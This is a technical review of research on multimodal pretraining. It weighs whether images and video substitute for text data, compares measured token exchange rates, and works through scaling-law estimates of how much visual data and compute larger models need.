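*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han et al., 2026) investigates why visual data sometimes helps with text and sometimes hurts. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion visual tokens, changing only the kind of picture. They then compared each model's text perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

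The simplest pictures helped the most. Plain coloured backgrounds lowered perplexity by 0.211 and random noise lowered it by 0.183, while video raised it by 0.052 and photographs by 0.075. Han and colleagues conclude that training on a second kind of data can improve a model's performance on the first, but both kinds share a limited set of parameters, and complex pictures take up more of them.

Coloured backgrounds may help because predicting something very easy makes the training process work better. The benefit can't come from knowledge of the world, since a plain red square contains almost none. Longer training doesn't seem to explain it either. In a control run, the model processed the visual tokens but was not rewarded for predicting them, and its results were close to those of the text-only model. Even if easy prediction does help, that gives developers no reason to collect the world's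 video, because informative pictures didn't improve results.

The small losses from video and photographs may not be real. In separate runs on a trillion tokens each, Han and colleagues kept text at half of the data and varied the share of captioning in the rest. Perplexity ranged from 15.98 to 16.06 with no clear trend, a spread about as large as the reported harm from photographs. All their experiments started from the same random seed, so they didn't directly measure how much results vary by chance. Tong and colleagues, with ten times as much training data, had found that video helped slightly on web text. Together, the two studies don't establish whether video helps or hurts.

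The model's design made a larger difference than the choice between video and photographs. Each layer of these models has an attention part, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Han and colleagues trained several designs on web text and the coloured backgrounds:

| Design | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Text and pictures share everything | +0.272 |
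| Separate feed-forward parts, shared attention | −0.211 |
| Separate feed-forward parts and separate attention | −0.045 |
| Everything separate | about 0 |

The same pictures made the model worse at text under one design and better under another. Sharing attention seems to let what the model learns from one kind of data improve its handling of the other, while separate feed-forward parts keep the two from competing for the same parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can learn a similar separation by sending text and pictures through different subnetworks. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues, who used only mixture-of-experts models, saw no harm to text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) proposes a formula that treats transfer between kinds of data and competition for parameters as separate quantities.

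### Adding pictures to a finished text model

A developer who runs short of text will usually have a strong text model already, and may prefer to add video to it instead of starting again. Han and colleagues tested how introducing visual data later in training affects a model. They trained each model on a trillion tokens in total, beginning with between zero and 800 billion tokens of pure text and then switching to an even mixture of text and visual data.

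The longer Han and colleagues trained models on text before adding images, the worse the models became at most visual tasks, an effect they call "vision laziness". In models first trained on a lot of text, the parts of the network that handle images produced weaker signals, and the models made less use of image tokens when processing the words that followed. These models could often predict from the text what a picture was likely to show, so they needed the picture itself less. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) also found that starting with text alone lowered scores on questions about images, even though the total number of captioned images stayed the same.

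Including images from the start of training was slightly better for text, as well as for vision, than adding them later. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches in runs of 2 trillion tokens each, with equal amounts of text. The model trained on images from the start averaged 52.9% on text benchmarks, and the one first given images 60% of the way through averaged 51.8%. In smaller runs, adding images later had appeared to improve text scores a little, but those models had also trained on more text. A model that began with 800 billion tokens of text trained on 900 billion text tokens in total, while one that mixed in images from the start trained on 500 billion.

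Adding video after a model has been trained on text may still improve its grasp of text somewhat. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on 64 billion visual tokens from uncaptioned YouTube clips. The model had to predict each visual token from the ones before it. They then trained it to answer questions about images, and gave a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B the same image-question training but no video. Across 14 text benchmarks, the copy trained on video averaged 48.9% and the other 48.0%.

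At least part of the difference arises because training on video limited the damage from learning to answer questions about images, which made both copies worse at mathematics. On a set of school-level word problems, the copy without video scored 23.5 points lower than the original Qwen3-1.7B, and the copy with video scored 18.6 points lower. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model already used to visual tokens has to change less when it learns to answer questions about them. This helps someone who wants a model that can process images, but someone who only wanted better text performance would have kept the original. Training the model to predict a caption of the next frame, instead of its visual tokens, lowered the text average by 1.5 points, another sign that captions are a poor substitute for ordinary writing.

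### Synergy or no harm?

Both Tong and colleagues and Han and colleagues describe text and visual data as having "synergy", and they have good evidence for it in one direction, from text to images. When Han and colleagues kept the visual data fixed and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, models improved on every group of questions about images and at producing images from a description. Tong and colleagues also found that adding text improved image generation at every budget they tried.

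Transfer from images to text was much weaker than the reverse. When Tong and colleagues added image data to a fixed amount of text, performance improved slightly on web text and fell slightly on Notes. Han and colleagues found that training on captions slightly worsened text performance, while training on image generation made no consistent difference. Kimi K2.5's developers claim that joint training improves both language and vision. For language in general, these experiments support only the weaker claim that joint training need not do harm.

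The drawback is clearer when visual data replaces text. Han and colleagues trained models on a trillion tokens each, varying the share of text and splitting the rest equally between captioning and image generation.

| Text tokens (billions) | Visual data (billions of tokens) | Text perplexity | Average text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 19.27 | 41.9% |
| 300 | 700 | 16.73 | 45.0% |
| 500 | 500 | 15.98 | 46.6% |
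| 700 | 300 | 15.68 | 47.0% |
| 900 | 100 | 15.48 | 48.1% |

The model with 100 billion text tokens had nine times as much visual data as text, and it still did far worse than the others. Brown and colleagues chose a mixture of 70% text and 30% captioned images, which gave the best visual understanding of the mixtures they tried. They also report a small drop in text performance.

Developers who want text ability and still have good unused text should therefore choose it over visual data. Those who have run out can still train on the old text again, an option that neither Tong and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested. Repeated text still improves a model somewhat, so it is better for text ability than visual data that leaves text loss unchanged.

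## What is the measured exchange rate between multimodal and text tokens?

Published estimates of a multimodal token's value for predicting ordinary text range from −0.5 to 0.77 text tokens. A negative rate means adding the data increases text loss. Web documents with images among the text have the highest rate. Captioned images have a lower rate, which was negative in a study where the model also had to learn to produce the images. The positive rates are probably due in large part to the text accompanying the images. All the estimates come from models far smaller than commercial ones, and none covers raw video.

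### Effective data transferred

The idea of measuring transfer in units of data comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. At OpenAI, they trained some models only on Python code and others on English text first and then on Python. They then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, without the English, to predict Python equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and when Python was scarce it followed a simple formula:

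D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of Python characters the model trained on, and N is its parameter count. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula estimates that training on English was equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or 470 times as much as the model had. The formula is only a rough guide, since the paper's chart shows a multiple nearer 1,000 for this case. The English came from a collection of 24 billion characters. Dividing 140 million by 24 billion gives an exchange rate of about 0.006 characters of Python for each character of English.

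The benefit depends heavily on how much of the target data a developer already has. Ten times as much Python raises the transferred amount by only about half. When more than 100 million characters of Python were available, models with a million parameters did better training on Python alone than starting from English. A developer who hopes to replace text with images is closer to this situation, because the target is text and the developer already has trillions of tokens of it.

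Transfer also depends on how similar the two kinds of data are. In the same example, the formula gives almost four times as much transferred data when half of the pretraining data is code in other programming languages. By the same reasoning, illustrated web pages should help a model predict text more than short captions do.

### Synergy and competition

Two years later, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed a scaling law that accounts for how two kinds of data help or hinder each other when one model trains on both. They ran more than 250 experiments at Meta with text, code, speech, images, captioned images and molecules. Each image became 1,024 tokens. For a training set split equally between data of kinds i and j, the law is

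L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D_i + D_j)^β

The part in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C is the synergy, the most the two kinds can help each other. The last two terms represent competition, which arises because both kinds share one model and one training run. The constants in these terms differ for each pair of data types.

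Competition shrinks as the model and the training set grow, while C stays the same. Small models therefore do worse on the mixture than two separate models would, and large ones may do better. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where competition and C balance the competition barrier. They used their formula to predict that speech and text would reach this barrier at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. They trained a model of that size, and it did significantly better than separate speech and text models.

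This law can't supply an exchange rate for text, because it predicts the average loss on both kinds of data. A model trained on text and captioned images could lower that average just by getting better at images.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, also argue that synergy varies with the share of data that comes in pairs, such as a picture with its description. They say earlier researchers never varied this share while holding the total amount of data fixed. In one experiment, small networks received images and sound recordings of digits and had to give four answers. One answer depended only on the image, another only on the recording, and a third appeared in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of one number from the image and one from the recording. Only paired examples improved the fourth answer, and only after the network had trained on several thousand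 of them. Unpaired images and recordings helped with the other three, as long as the training data also included some pairs.

Text loss is measured without any picture, so knowledge like the fourth answer can't lower it. Only knowledge that pictures and text both carry can transfer. Ma and Narayanan's formula gives this shared knowledge its own term, with a rate for converting one kind of data into the other. If language models work the same way, a single exchange rate averages over very different kinds of knowledge. Pictures might help a lot with questions about layout and not at all with grammar or dates, which would fit the gains Wu and colleagues found on written questions about mazes and maps. But Ma and Narayanan tested only classification tasks and left generative pretraining for later work.

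### Separate rates for documents and captions

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Japanese company Noetra, has a separate formula for text loss. It applies both to models that train on text and images from the start and to models that begin with text alone:

text loss = L₀ + A/(T + wM)^α + penalty

T is the number of text tokens, M is the number of multimodal tokens, and L₀ is the loss that a model of this size would approach with unlimited text. The middle term is the usual penalty for limited data, except that each multimodal token counts as w text tokens. For models of about 300 million parameters, w was 0.765 for interleaved documents and 0.438 for captioned images.

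The last term is a separate penalty for training on data that differs from ordinary text:

penalty = B₀ × ρ × Φ

ρ = kR/(kR + 1 − R)

Φ = 1 − (1 + (kR + 1 − R)S/τ)^−β

R is the multimodal share of the mixture and S is how long the model trains on it. B₀ is the largest possible penalty. The factor ρ rises from 0 when the mixture has no multimodal data to 1 when it has only multimodal data, and k determines how quickly it rises. Φ rises from 0 to 1 as training on the mixture continues, and τ and β determine how quickly.

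An experiment on the order of training shows why the formula needs a penalty. The researchers trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same amounts of text and captioned images, about 56 billion tokens in total. Text loss was 3.41 when they mixed the two throughout training, with captioned images making up 45% of the mixture. It was 3.53 when they started with text alone and then used a mixture that was 78% captioned images. Because the token counts were the same, a fixed rate per token can't explain the difference. The penalty term gives a rise of 0.13, close to the measured 0.12. When the second stage contained only captioned images, text loss was 6.31, and the researchers say their formula no longer applies there.

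The exchange rate also depends on the direction of transfer. For predicting the words in interleaved documents, a text token was worth 1.34 interleaved tokens. For predicting captions, it was worth only 0.013 caption tokens, so text alone barely helped the models predict captions.

The rates of 0.765 and 0.438 appear to count parts of images as tokens. The researchers measure training in steps of about a million tokens, made up of 256 sequences of 4,096 positions each. Their encoder turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into one position, so an image fills many positions.

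This makes the rate depend partly on the encoder's design. Suppose a picture takes up 200 positions and its description 100. At a rate of 0.438, the 300 positions are worth 131.4 text tokens. If a different encoder represented the same picture with 50 positions and the model learned just as much, the pair would still be worth 131.4 text tokens, but the rate would be 131.4/150, or 0.88. Anyone who applies a measured rate to the world's stock of images must therefore count tokens the same way as in the experiment that produced the rate.

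### When the penalty outweighs the gain

Suppose a developer has 10,000 steps' worth of text, about 10.5 billion tokens, and adds an equal amount of interleaved data from the start of training. In the fit for interleaved data, A is 89.6 and α is 0.63. The data term is

Text alone: 89.6/10,000^0.63 = 0.2706

With interleaved data: 89.6/(10,000 + 0.765 × 10,000)^0.63 = 0.1892

The gain is 0.0814 nats. For the penalty, B₀ is 0.182, k is 0.185, τ is 7.4 steps and β is 0.299. With R = 0.5 and 20,000 steps of training on the mixture,

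ρ = 0.0925/0.5925 = 0.156

Φ = 1 − (1 + 0.5925 × 20,000/7.4)^−0.299 = 0.890

penalty = 0.182 × 0.156 × 0.890 = 0.0253

Adding the interleaved data therefore lowers text loss by 0.056 nats. A model trained on text alone would need about 14,500 steps to reach the same loss. The 10,000 extra steps lowered text loss as much as 4,500 steps of text would have, so the net exchange rate is 0.45, not 0.765.

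The table repeats the calculation for captioned images and for ten times as much data.

| Data added to an equal amount of text | Steps of each | Gain (nats) | Penalty (nats) | Change in text loss | Net exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved documents | 10,000 | 0.081 | 0.025 | −0.056 | 0.45 |
| Interleaved documents | 100,000 (extrapolated) | 0.019 | 0.027 | +0.008 | −0.17 |
| Captioned images | 10,000 | 0.056 | 0.066 | +0.010 | −0.06 |
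| Captioned images | 100,000 (extrapolated) | 0.013 | 0.069 | +0.056 | −0.63 |

Captioned images slightly worsen text loss even in the smaller case, although each token nominally counts as 0.438 of a text token. Interleaved documents help at first, but the gain shrinks by about three quarters with every tenfold increase in data, while the penalty hardly changes. By this formula, the documents stop helping at about 59,000 steps of each kind, or 62 billion tokens.

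The results for 100,000 steps are much less certain because they describe a run of 200,000 steps, and the longest test with a reported full length was 84,000 steps. On runs held out from the fit, the formula's typical error was only 0.0015 nats for text with interleaved data, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on runs more than twice as long.

The formula may also overstate the penalty in a finished model. The researchers kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) constant, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of training. When the researchers lowered it, models trained on mixtures with little text recovered a substantial part of what they had lost.

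How fast the gain shrinks is also uncertain, because it depends on the exponent of 0.63, which is unusually high. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* reports 0.34 for text in larger models. At that value, a tenfold increase in data would reduce the gain by a little over half, and interleaved documents would keep helping for much longer.

Using a larger model would not remove the penalty, though. The researchers trained models of up to 3.5 billion parameters, and the mixture had practically the same effect on text loss at every size.

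### How much computation a mixture needs

In their July 2026 study, Wu and colleagues approached the question through computing power. Their estimate that the mixture with the most multimodal data needs 16.9% more computation than text alone to reach the same text loss comes from fitting a curve to each mixture's best text loss at every level of computation:

L = E + (K/C)^β

C is the computation spent on text tokens. E and β are the same for all mixtures, and K depends on r, the ratio of multimodal tokens to text tokens. Dividing a mixture's K by the K for text alone gives the text computation the mixture needs to reach a given loss, as a fraction of what training on text alone needs. Multiplying that fraction by 1 + r adds the computation spent on multimodal tokens.

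The results also imply an exchange rate. If each multimodal token replaced w text tokens in a model of the same size, the mixture would need 1/(1 + wr) as much text computation. Solving for w at each ratio gives the last column.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Text computation, relative to text alone | Total computation, relative to text alone | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 | 0.50 |
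| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 | 0.37 |

At the highest ratio, about 225 billion text tokens and 67 billion multimodal tokens would be equivalent to 250 billion text tokens. The developer would need 25 billion fewer text tokens but use 17% more computation.

The saving is smaller if the developer also adjusts the size of the model. Wu and colleagues found that the best number of text tokens grows roughly as the 0.35 power of the computation used on text. Reducing that computation by 10% therefore lowers the best number of text tokens by about 4%, or 9 billion, and the best model size by 7%. They compared the best models at each level of computation, so their results don't guarantee that a model of a fixed size would reach the same loss.

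The implied rate falls as the multimodal share rises. When the ratio rose from 0.2 to 0.3, each additional multimodal token was worth only about 0.19 text tokens. The exact number is unreliable because it depends on a small difference between two fitted values, but a declining rate is to be expected if the model soon learns the most useful part of the new data.

### Pictures or accompanying words?

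Wu and colleagues counted image patches as tokens but trained their models only to predict words. The rate of 0.37 could therefore arise even if the models learned nothing about language from the pictures. If 37% of the multimodal tokens were words, and each was as useful as a word of ordinary text, the words alone would produce that rate. The team later replaced the pictures with blank images and text loss didn't change, which supports this explanation.

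Words could also account for the higher exchange rates of interleaved documents. An article with 1,000 tokens of text and one picture of 250 tokens is 80% text. If its text were as good as other web text, its exchange rate would be 0.8 even if the model learned nothing from the picture. The Noetra researchers measured 0.765 after filtering the documents to match the quality of their ordinary text. They don't report what share of the tokens were words, so this explanation is a guess. It would also explain why captioned images, which have fewer words per picture, have lower rates.

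If it's right, the positive exchange rates mostly measure text that developers could have used without the images. Interleaved documents come from the same web pages as ordinary text datasets, so some of their words may already be in those datasets. Multiplying a rate of 0.765 by all the world's visual tokens would then be a serious mistake, because most photographs and videos come with far less text than a web article.

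### Does the penalty last?

Wu and colleagues found that multimodal data still helped slightly after 250 billion text tokens. For the same amounts of data, 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion interleaved tokens, the Noetra formula predicts a gain of 0.004 nats and a penalty of 0.009, so the mixture would be slightly worse than text alone. This prediction is another extrapolation, from smaller models with a different design.

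Part of the disagreement comes from the formulas. Wu and colleagues assumed that text loss approaches the same minimum, E, for every mixture. Under that assumption, multimodal data can change how quickly text loss falls but not the minimum it approaches. The Noetra formula allows a lasting penalty, which must eventually outweigh any gain because the data term keeps shrinking. Neither group trained long enough to show which assumption is right.

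*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* agrees with Wu and colleagues on this point, arguing that with unlimited text and an unlimited model, other kinds of data shouldn't change the lowest possible text loss. That seems reasonable in principle, since a large enough model could keep the two kinds of knowledge separate. But real models are limited, so a penalty that fades only at enormous scale would still matter to the people training them.

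### Visual tokens that cancel text

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, from October 2026, describes 268 training runs on text, captioned images and audio. The models had between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters in total and trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The paper adjusts the ordinary scaling law by replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number:

D_eff = D_unique × φ × exp(sum of v × h)

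D_unique is the number of distinct tokens of the kind being predicted, and φ accounts for repeated training on them. For each other kind of data, h is its share of the mixture and v measures its effect, which is positive if it helps, as extra data would, and negative if it interferes, as losing data would.

For the effect of vision on text, v was −0.558. The paper gives the example of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens, using an approximation that works for small effects:

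0.558 × (1,000/1,100) × 100 billion ≈ 51 billion

The vision tokens cancel about 51 billion text tokens, an exchange rate of −0.51.

The effect on text loss is small. Losing 5% of the text raises the data term of the scaling law by only 1.7%, and that term is just one part of the loss. The formula also reduces the model's effective size for text, because text and images share its parameters. In the same example, text loses about 4% of the parameters, which raises the model-size term by 1.4%. Total text loss would rise by less than either percentage, which is consistent with the small effects in other controlled experiments.

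The exact value of v is also poorly established. The estimate was −0.04 when the researchers fitted the formula to their two smallest models, −0.28 with all but the largest, and −0.56 with all six. Removing every transfer term from the formula left its average error almost unchanged and slightly improved its predictions for text, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. But removing the adjustment for shared parameters raised the average error by 38%. The runs therefore give better evidence that vision uses some of the model's capacity than that it cancels a particular amount of text.

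Vision may look worse here than in the other two studies because these models also learned to generate images. Half of the examples put the caption first and trained the model to produce the picture. When the researchers measured transfer in the other direction, from text to vision, they found that text helped models understand images (v = +0.40) but interfered with generating them (v = −0.72). Generating images could likewise be what interferes with text, though the researchers didn't test that separately. Another possible reason is that the vision data contained no interleaved documents, which had the highest exchange rate in the Noetra experiments.

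Audio had almost no effect on text. The main fit gave v = +0.146, but repeating it on random subsets of the runs gave an average of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the true value could easily be zero.

On three runs held out of the fit, eight of the formula's nine predictions came within 2.6% of the measured loss. One of these runs used a larger model, with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. The ninth prediction, for text loss in a finished text model that then trained mostly on images and audio, was off by 6.7% because text loss rose sharply and didn't have time to recover.

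### Repeating visual data

The same study measured how much a model gains from training on visual data more than once. Its formula for repetition is

φ = 1 + R*(1 − exp(−(n − 1)/R*))

where n is the number of passes over the data and R* is the most that all the extra passes together can be worth, measured in passes over new data. For vision, R* was 1.00. A second pass was worth 63% of a pass over new images, a third was worth 23%, and a fifth only 3%. However often a model repeats its images, they can never be worth more than about twice their original number. Audio held up somewhat better, with a limit of 2.76 times.

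This weakens the case for a large effective stock of video. The estimate that filtered YouTube footage is worth 130 to 530 trillion text tokens assumed five useful passes over the data. With the limit measured for images, the total would be only about 50 to 210 trillion. The limit might be higher or lower for video than for captioned images. It may also depend on the model's design, since the researchers cite evidence that mixture-of-experts models like theirs overfit repeated data faster than other designs.

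These values of φ describe how well the models learned the visual data, but the repetition runs also provide indirect evidence about transfer to text. Text loss was practically the same whether a model trained on 25 billion different vision tokens or on the same 5 billion five times. If the models had been learning facts from the pictures that helped them predict text, five times as many different pictures should have helped more. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' result from blanking out the pictures, and the two teams encoded images differently.

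### Comparing the rates

The table lists the exchange rates for text loss, with parts of images counted as tokens in all of them. The net rates for the Noetra experiments assume 10.5 billion text tokens and 10.5 billion multimodal tokens.

| Source | Data added to text | Text tokens per multimodal token | What the rate counts | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* | Interleaved documents | 0.765 before the penalty, 0.45 after | Image patches and words together | About 300 million parameters |
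| *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* | Captioned images | 0.438 before the penalty, −0.06 after | Image patches and words together | About 300 million parameters |
| Wu and colleagues | Captioned images and interleaved documents | 0.37 to 0.50, implied by computation | Image patches and words, with only words predicted | Up to 3 billion active parameters and 250 billion text tokens |
| *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* | Captioned images | −0.51 at one vision token per ten text tokens | Image codes and words, with both predicted | Up to 8.3 billion total parameters and 150 billion tokens |
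| *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* | Audio | About 0 | Sound codes and words | Up to 8.3 billion total parameters and 150 billion tokens |

The largest text set in the table, 250 billion tokens, is 0.7% of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. At Qwen3's scale, adding text, or any data that substitutes for it, would lower the loss by less. The main question these fits leave open is whether the penalties would shrink too, which could determine whether the exchange rate for a large model is slightly above or below zero.

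No one has fitted an exchange rate for raw video, even though it makes up most of the world's visual data. The closest evidence is the experiment by Tong and colleagues, in which video without words barely changed text loss. If multimodal data can replace text mainly because of the words it contains, the rate for video without words should be close to zero.

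## How much visual data and compute does a growing model need?

A larger model needs more data of every kind, but its need for visual data may rise much faster than its need for text. In the study with the largest effect, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs 14 times as much visual data per token of text. Most other studies found that this ratio changed little or fell. By most of these estimates, there are plenty of images and video online for models of today's sizes, and developers are more likely to run short of the computing power to train on them.

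### Finding the best split at a fixed budget

Researchers look for the best split between model size and data by fixing the computing budget and training several models that each use all of it. By C = 6ND, a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations pays for 100 billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model, or 50 billion tokens with a model twice as large. The smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little data, so a plot of loss against the logarithm of model size has the shape of a U. The researchers fit a parabola to it and read off the model size at the bottom. After repeating this at several budgets, they fit a power law through the low points:

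N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

The exponents add up to one because N × D must grow in proportion to C. If b is 0.63 instead of the usual 0.5, 100 times the compute requires 18 times the data instead of 10 times.

The exponents follow from the ordinary scaling law. The best split between model size N and data D satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so D grows as N^(α/β). Data therefore has to grow faster than the model if the penalty for a small model shrinks faster than the penalty for too little data (α > β).

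### Fourteen times as much visual data

Tong and colleagues ran this experiment for text and vision separately, with models that predict words and also reconstruct images from noise. For dense models, the best amount of data grew as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for vision. Dividing each data exponent by its model exponent gives the growth of data with model size:

Text: D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

Vision: D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

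The ratio of visual data to text therefore grows as N^0.57. Growing a model from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies the ratio by 100^0.57, or about 14, and growing it from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 1,000^0.57, or about 51.

These large numbers compare the two kinds of data at the same model size, which is the right comparison for one model that handles both. At the same computing budget C, the ratio grows only as C^0.10, so 100 times the computation raises it by a factor of 1.6. The best 100-billion-parameter model uses 18,000 times as much computation as the best 1-billion-parameter model under the language law, and about 250,000 times as much under the vision law. Tong and colleagues conclude that a developer of a large dense model must either give it too little visual data or use far more computation on text than text alone would justify.

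They found a smaller gap in mixture-of-experts models, where data grows as C^0.59 for text and C^0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the ratio of visual data to text rises about 5 times by 100 billion active parameters and 10 times by 1 trillion. The gap narrows because the need for text rises more than the need for visual data, which rises only slightly, so the smaller gap doesn't help a developer who is short of text.

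The calculation is also very sensitive to the exponents. If the model exponent for vision were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the ratio would rise 5.5-fold by 100 billion parameters instead of 14-fold. The experiments stopped at budgets of about 10²¹ operations, so the figures for a trillion parameters are a long extrapolation.

### How fast the visual stock would run out

The exponents give only rates of growth, so estimating total demand requires a starting point. The table assumes that a model with a billion parameters does best with 20 billion tokens each of text and visual data, which is the usual ratio for text, and extrapolates from there using the exponents that Tong and colleagues measured. Amounts are in trillions of tokens, and parameter counts for mixture-of-experts models include only active parameters.

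| Parameters | Text, dense | Visual, dense | Text, mixture-of-experts | Visual, mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 billion | 3.6 | 51 | 15 | 72 |
| 1 trillion | 48 | 2,600 | 420 | 4,300 |

Tong and colleagues sampled one video frame per second and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, each frame gives 256 visual tokens, so YouTube's 8.8 trillion seconds of video come to about 2,250 trillion tokens. These are the tokens a model would process, not text-token equivalents. A 100-billion-parameter model would need 2 or 3% of them, and a trillion-parameter model would need more than the total.

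If developers filtered the footage as they do web text, keeping 10 to 40% of it, they would have 225 to 900 trillion visual tokens left. That is still ample for the smaller of the two models. But in some studies of image generators, the best starting ratio is about 200 tokens per parameter. With that starting ratio, the 100-billion-parameter model would need 510 to 720 trillion tokens, about as much as filtering leaves.

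Computing power would probably run out first. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on 2,600 trillion visual tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 1,500 times what DeepSeek used for its largest model. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year, as Epoch AI reports for the largest runs, the optimal amount of training data for a dense model grows by a factor of 2.4 a year for vision (4^0.63) and 2.1 for text (4^0.53). A stock ten times larger would then last 2.6 more years for vision and 3.1 for text. Visual data would run out somewhat faster than text, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the ratio of 14.

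### When the model predicts only words

Studies of models that read images but predict only words give quite different exponents. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 models, mostly on captions and interleaved documents. For early fusion, the best amount of data grew with model size N at almost the same rate whether they measured text loss (N^0.91) or loss on captions (N^0.92).

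*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) compared models that use a pretrained image encoder with models that receive raw patches. The data exponent for multimodal loss was 0.54 with the encoder and 0.43 without it, both lower than the exponents for text, which were close to 0.58. Removing the encoder probably shifts the balance towards larger models because the language model has to learn to process images as well as text. The shift looks real, since the 80% intervals for the model-size exponents don't overlap (0.458 to 0.472 with the encoder and 0.546 to 0.595 without it).

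The next table applies the same calculation to each study. The last column shows how the best ratio of multimodal data to text changes when a model becomes 100 times larger.

| Study | Text data exponent | Visual or multimodal data exponent | Change in relative need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | 14 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | 5 times |
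| Shukor and colleagues, captions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.05 times |
| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.4 times |
| Chen and colleagues, without encoder | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.07 times |
| Wu and colleagues, without encoder | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 0.7 to 1.4 times |
| *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 1 |

Much of the difference probably comes from what the model has to predict. Tong and colleagues measured vision by how well a model recovers the encoder's features for every patch of an image, including the background. In the studies by Shukor, Chen and Wu, an image matters only as far as it helps the model predict the words beside it. Those words are language, so it makes sense that these studies' exponents resemble those for text.

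This can't be the whole explanation. The models in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* predicted image codes one by one, and the best amounts of visual data and text still grew in step. Those models used a fixed dictionary of codes, whereas Tong and colleagues used continuous features. The paper also counted all parameters instead of only the active ones. Either difference could affect the exponents.

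Exponents from different studies are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained mixture-of-experts models without an encoder, and both teams included Tencent researchers. Yet Wu's team found a data exponent of 0.35 for plain text and Chen's team found 0.57, a gap twice as large as the one between text and vision in the dense models of Tong and colleagues. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, but their results differ on whether a growing model needs relatively more visual data.

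Chen and colleagues found that models without an encoder needed more computation to reach the same multimodal loss, but the gap shrank as compute budgets grew. They predict that it will close at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, well within the budgets of large developers. The gap closed fastest for science and mathematics questions, which often include simple diagrams, and much more slowly for captions of natural images.

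### Training on images or video alone

Henighan and colleagues published the first scaling laws for images and video in 2020. Their video dataset held about 700,000 clips totaling only 100 hours. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.71 for video and between C^0.64 and C^0.75 for images, close to the figure for text at the time. Data would need to grow only as about C^0.3, so a hundred times the compute would require about four times the footage.

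That estimate is probably too low. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, point out that Henighan and colleagues used losses from partway through long training runs in place of the results of shorter runs. This shortcut overstates the benefit of a larger model relative to that of more data. It may also have lowered the data exponent that Wu and colleagues found, since they read losses from training curves in a similar way.

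Yan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to predict images of 32 by 32 pixels one pixel at a time. The best amount of training data grew as C^0.45, where C is compute. When they measured how well the model completed the bottom half of an image, the exponent rose to 0.51, perhaps because a model needs more varied examples to learn convincing textures. The best ratio was over 400 pixels per parameter, compared with 20 tokens per parameter for text, but much of that difference may be because a pixel carries so little meaning.

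Yan and colleagues also projected how many images a very large training run of 10²⁴ operations would need. At 64 by 64 pixels, the best model for completing images would have about 20 billion parameters and train on 2 billion images. At 32 by 32 pixels, it would train on 16 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the internet may hold 10 trillion images, so Yan and colleagues conclude that computation, not data, is the bottleneck. The projection extends almost 3,000 times beyond their largest run, but the estimated supply is so large that the conclusion could hold despite a large error.

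*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for image generators that work by removing noise. The researchers, at Luma AI, trained models of 60 million to 2 billion parameters to generate pictures from descriptions, with compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. The best model size and amount of data both grew with the square root of compute, at a ratio of about 200 image tokens per parameter. A model can thus need ten times as much data as a language model of the same size without that multiple rising as the model grows. Chickering and colleagues cite concurrent work by Ge and colleagues on images and video that also found a greater need for data than in language models.

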